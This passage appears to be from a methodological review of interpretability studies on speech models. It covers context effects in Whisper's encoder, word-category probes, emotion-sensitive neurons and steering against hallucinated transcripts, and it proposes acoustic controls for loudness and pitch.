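Glazer and colleagues also tested whether context influences the encoder. They synthesised 700 sentences with an unexpected word that resembles a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then ran the models again, each time replacing one component's output, partly or fully, with its output for white noise.

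| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored by a patch | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Restored by a patch in the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Restored by a patch in the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

They conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about meaning that can override the sound. This is plausible because every encoder layer can draw on the whole sentence, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The encoder and decoder counts overlap heavily, which suggests that an error counted as restored if any patch fixed it. Whisper has 64 attention and feed-forward components in its encoder and 96 in its decoder. If each patch had an independent 2% chance of reversing a close decision, at least one of the 160 would do so 96% of the time.

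The missing control is to apply the same patches to sentences in which the speaker really said "white rice". If noise changes "rice" to "lice" about as often in those sentences, the patches are merely disrupting close decisions. If it rarely does, the patches are probably removing the influence of context.

The paper's work on repetition includes a better comparison. Whisper sometimes writes the same words over and over, and the researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to cause this. Patching the cross-attention component at layer 23, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, fixed 76% of the cases. Patching a single attention head at layer 18, out of 640 in the decoder, fixed 78%. The same interventions on the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward components had no measurable effect, so not just any disturbance of the decoder stops the repetition. Because the researchers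 searched through many components to find these, the percentages are worth confirming on new recordings.

### Word categories without an acoustic baseline

To support the claim about meaning, Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes to tell apart categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing. They synthesised 50 words in each of 11 categories, with the same voice settings throughout, and averaged the encoder's output over time. Accuracy for pairs of categories rose through the upper layers and reached an average of 85.6% at the last one, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper gives the number of pairs as 66 in one place and 47 in another, although 11 categories allow only 55.)

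They didn't compare these probes with an acoustic baseline or an untrained encoder, which is a serious gap because words in a category often sound alike. Country names were the easiest category, with an average of 91.2%, and many end in "-ia" or "-land". Professions, at 84.2%, often end in "-er" or "-ist". Word length could also help the probes, especially if their input is averaged over Whisper's full 30-second window, because a longer word fills more of it. But shared endings can't be the whole explanation, because academic subjects reached only 73.0% even though many end in "-ology" or "-ics".

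The individual results are also imprecise. Scores such as 93.3% and 96.7% match 28 and 29 correct answers out of 30, and with 30 test words, an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Two baselines would help, one using the word's duration and average log-mel spectrum, and the other using counts of its phones and pairs of neighbouring phones. The researchers could also choose words that sound similar across categories, such as "banker" and "hammer". If the probe still separated professions from tools, meaning would be a much more likely explanation.

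### Emotion-sensitive units in three audio-language models

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for individual neurons that matter for one emotion. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three datasets of emotional speech. Each model chose the speaker's emotion from a list whose order changed from clip to clip.

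They recorded units in the feed-forward parts of the language model, using only clips that the model had classified correctly. For each unit and emotion, they calculated how often the unit's value was above zero, then compared four ways of ranking the units. The simplest picks the units that are most often active for the target emotion. Another picks those whose activity is most concentrated on few emotions, measured by entropy. The two that worked best use

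deviation = |P(target) − average P over all emotions|

margin = P(highest emotion) − P(second-highest emotion),

where P is the share of the time that the unit is active. Suppose one unit is active 96% of the time for anger and 94% for three other emotions, and another is active 60% of the time for anger and 20% for the others. The simplest ranking prefers the first unit, although it hardly distinguishes anger from anything else. Its margin is 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the second unit.

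For each emotion, they selected the top 0.5% of units and either set them to zero or multiplied their values to steer the model towards that emotion. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for units chosen by margin. The random column shows the average for five randomly chosen sets of the same size.

| Model | Random units off | Selected units off: target emotion | Selected units off: other emotions | Steering: target emotion | Steering: other emotions |
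|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.3 | −13.5 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.5 | −11.7 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.1 | −14.6 | +0.7 | +3.4 | −0.7 |

The unmodified models were right 45% to 65% of the time, so a loss of 12 to 15 points is substantial. The results for the other emotions and for random units make general damage an unlikely explanation. Switching off the units selected by the simplest ranking did cause general damage in Audio Flamingo 3, where it reduced accuracy by 34.6 points on the target emotion and 35.3 on the others. Larger sets selected by margin also began to affect other emotions.

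These results are good evidence that the selected units influence the answer, but they don't show how. If the model became less likely to answer "angry" regardless of the clip, accuracy on angry clips would fall and accuracy on the others would rise slightly, which is roughly the pattern in the table. If the recorded activity includes the model writing its answer, some of the units may just help produce the word "angry". Selecting units only from their activity on the audio would avoid this second problem.

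A follow-up, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), steered similar units while models converted neutral speech into emotional speech. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-Omni's output matched the requested emotion more often, by 9 points according to one automatic judge and 21 according to another. But its word error rate rose from 19% to 204%, which means more errors than there were words in the original. An automatic rating of naturalness fell only from 4.00 to 3.91 out of 5, so a researcher who checked naturalness alone would have missed the damage.

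### Loudness, pitch or emotion

Angry speech is usually louder than neutral speech, and its pitch tends to differ, so a unit that tracks either could pass all the tests above. It would be active for anger, and switching it off would make anger harder to recognise, while switching off random units would not. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman report no control for loudness or pitch. They found that many of the units also worked on a different collection of speech, but units that track loudness would do the same if anger is loud in both collections.

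There is some reason to suspect loudness. *Represented but Ignored* used a sparse autoencoder to find a few dozen latents that strongly influence the answer. For acted emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, the most influential latents correlated with clip energy at 0.51 to 0.73, so energy alone could account for 26% to 53% of their variance. These aren't the same units, and the correlations were weaker in other models, but the results show that parts of a model can both affect its emotional judgements and follow loudness.

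To test whether a model responds to anger or only to loudness, researchers need recordings in which the two vary independently. Actors could speak the same sentences in four ways (loud and angry, loud but not angry, quiet and angry, quiet but not angry), and listeners could confirm which recordings sound angry.

| Recording | Units that track loudness | Units that track anger |
|---|---|---|
| Shouted anger | Active | Active |
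| Quiet, cold anger | Inactive | Active |
| Neutral calling across a street | Active | Inactive |
| Quiet neutral speech | Inactive | Inactive |

Turning up the volume of a neutral clip wouldn't be enough, because a raised voice also has a different spectrum and some models rescale their input. The same design would work for pitch, using high and low voices instead of loud and quiet ones.

The researchers should then test whether loudness explains the result by switching units off. They could use the margin formula on neutral speech only to select the 0.5% of units that best separate loud from quiet clips. About 0.5% of the anger units would be in this set by chance. If 40% are, and switching off the loudness units harms the recognition of anger almost as much as switching off the anger units, loudness explains most of the original result. Loudness can't explain most of it if switching off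 the anger units still harms recognition in the quiet, cold recordings and switching off the loudness units doesn't.

In the follow-up on generated speech, human listeners judged the steered version a better match for the requested emotion in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%. The researchers had equalised the clips' volume, so overall loudness can't explain the preference, but pitch, speaking rate and changes of loudness within a clip still could.

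### Steering Whisper away from invented text

Whisper often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues tried to prevent these hallucinations by steering the encoder. They compared noise recordings that led to hallucinations with others that didn't. One method added the difference between the two groups' average representations. The other shifted only the 10 or 25 AudioSAE autoencoder latents that best predicted a hallucination.

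The table shows the results on about 27,000 recordings without speech and the errors on two collections of real speech. Plain steering was applied at the last layer. Latent steering was applied at the last layer in the small model and at layers 26 and 32 in the large one.

| | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, unmodified | 72.6% | 86.9% |
| Hallucinations, plain steering | 65.6% | 82.4% |
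| Hallucinations, latent steering | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| English word errors, latent steering | 3.5% → 4.5% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Chinese character errors, latent steering | 22.0% → 79.0% | 9.3% → 59.9% |

Steering greatly reduces hallucinations, but it also greatly raises the error rate on Chinese speech. The researchers attribute the higher error rate partly to the autoencoders, which were trained without Chinese speech. Averaged over the layers of the large model, passing Whisper's representations through an autoencoder without steering raised the Chinese error rate from 9.3% to 19.1% and lowered the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 78.7%. The unsteered autoencoder is therefore the right baseline for measuring what steering adds.

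An intervention could also lower the hallucination rate merely by making Whisper less confident. The study counts a noise recording as hallucinated if Whisper's own filter would let the text through, and that filter blocks text only when the model assigns a low probability both to speech being present and to the words it wrote. Steering at the first layer of the small model cut the hallucination rate to 0.9% but raised the word error rate on clear English speech to 124%, so the model had practically stopped working.

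The researchers don't report a control that shifts the same number of random latents by similar amounts. This control would be easy to run, although the modest harm to English at the last layer makes general damage less likely there. They also don't test whether the selected latents track simple properties of the noise. In the large model, 93% of the training clips from one noise collection caused hallucinations and 69% from another, so the latents may partly reflect differences between the collections. A classifier that used only each clip's log-mel spectrum would show how well such differences predict hallucinations.

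### What a direction stands for

Comparisons with random units and equal-length vectors, along with damage checks, can show that an effect is specific to a unit or direction, but not what that unit or direction represents. A direction for loudness would also pass these tests. The intervention therefore needs an acoustic control as well.

One way is to split the steering vector. The researcher first regresses the layer on loudness, pitch and other simple features, which gives a direction for each feature. The vector v then divides into a part that lies within those directions and a part perpendicular to all of them:

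v = v_acoustic + v_rest.

Suppose v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the loudness direction, the only acoustic direction in the analysis. Then v_acoustic, the part of v along the loudness direction, has length 0.8, and v_rest, the remainder, has length 0.6. The researcher rescales both to the same length, steers the model with each, and compares the effects with those of shuffled-label vectors. If only v_acoustic changes the model's answers, loudness is enough to explain the original result.

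If v_rest also changes the answers, the effect doesn't depend only on the linear directions for the chosen features. As with encoding probes, an omitted or non-linear acoustic feature could still explain the remaining effect. The next step is to find which sounds make the layer's output vary along v_rest, using recordings that match in loudness, pitch and spectrum but differ in the property the researcher believes v_rest represents.
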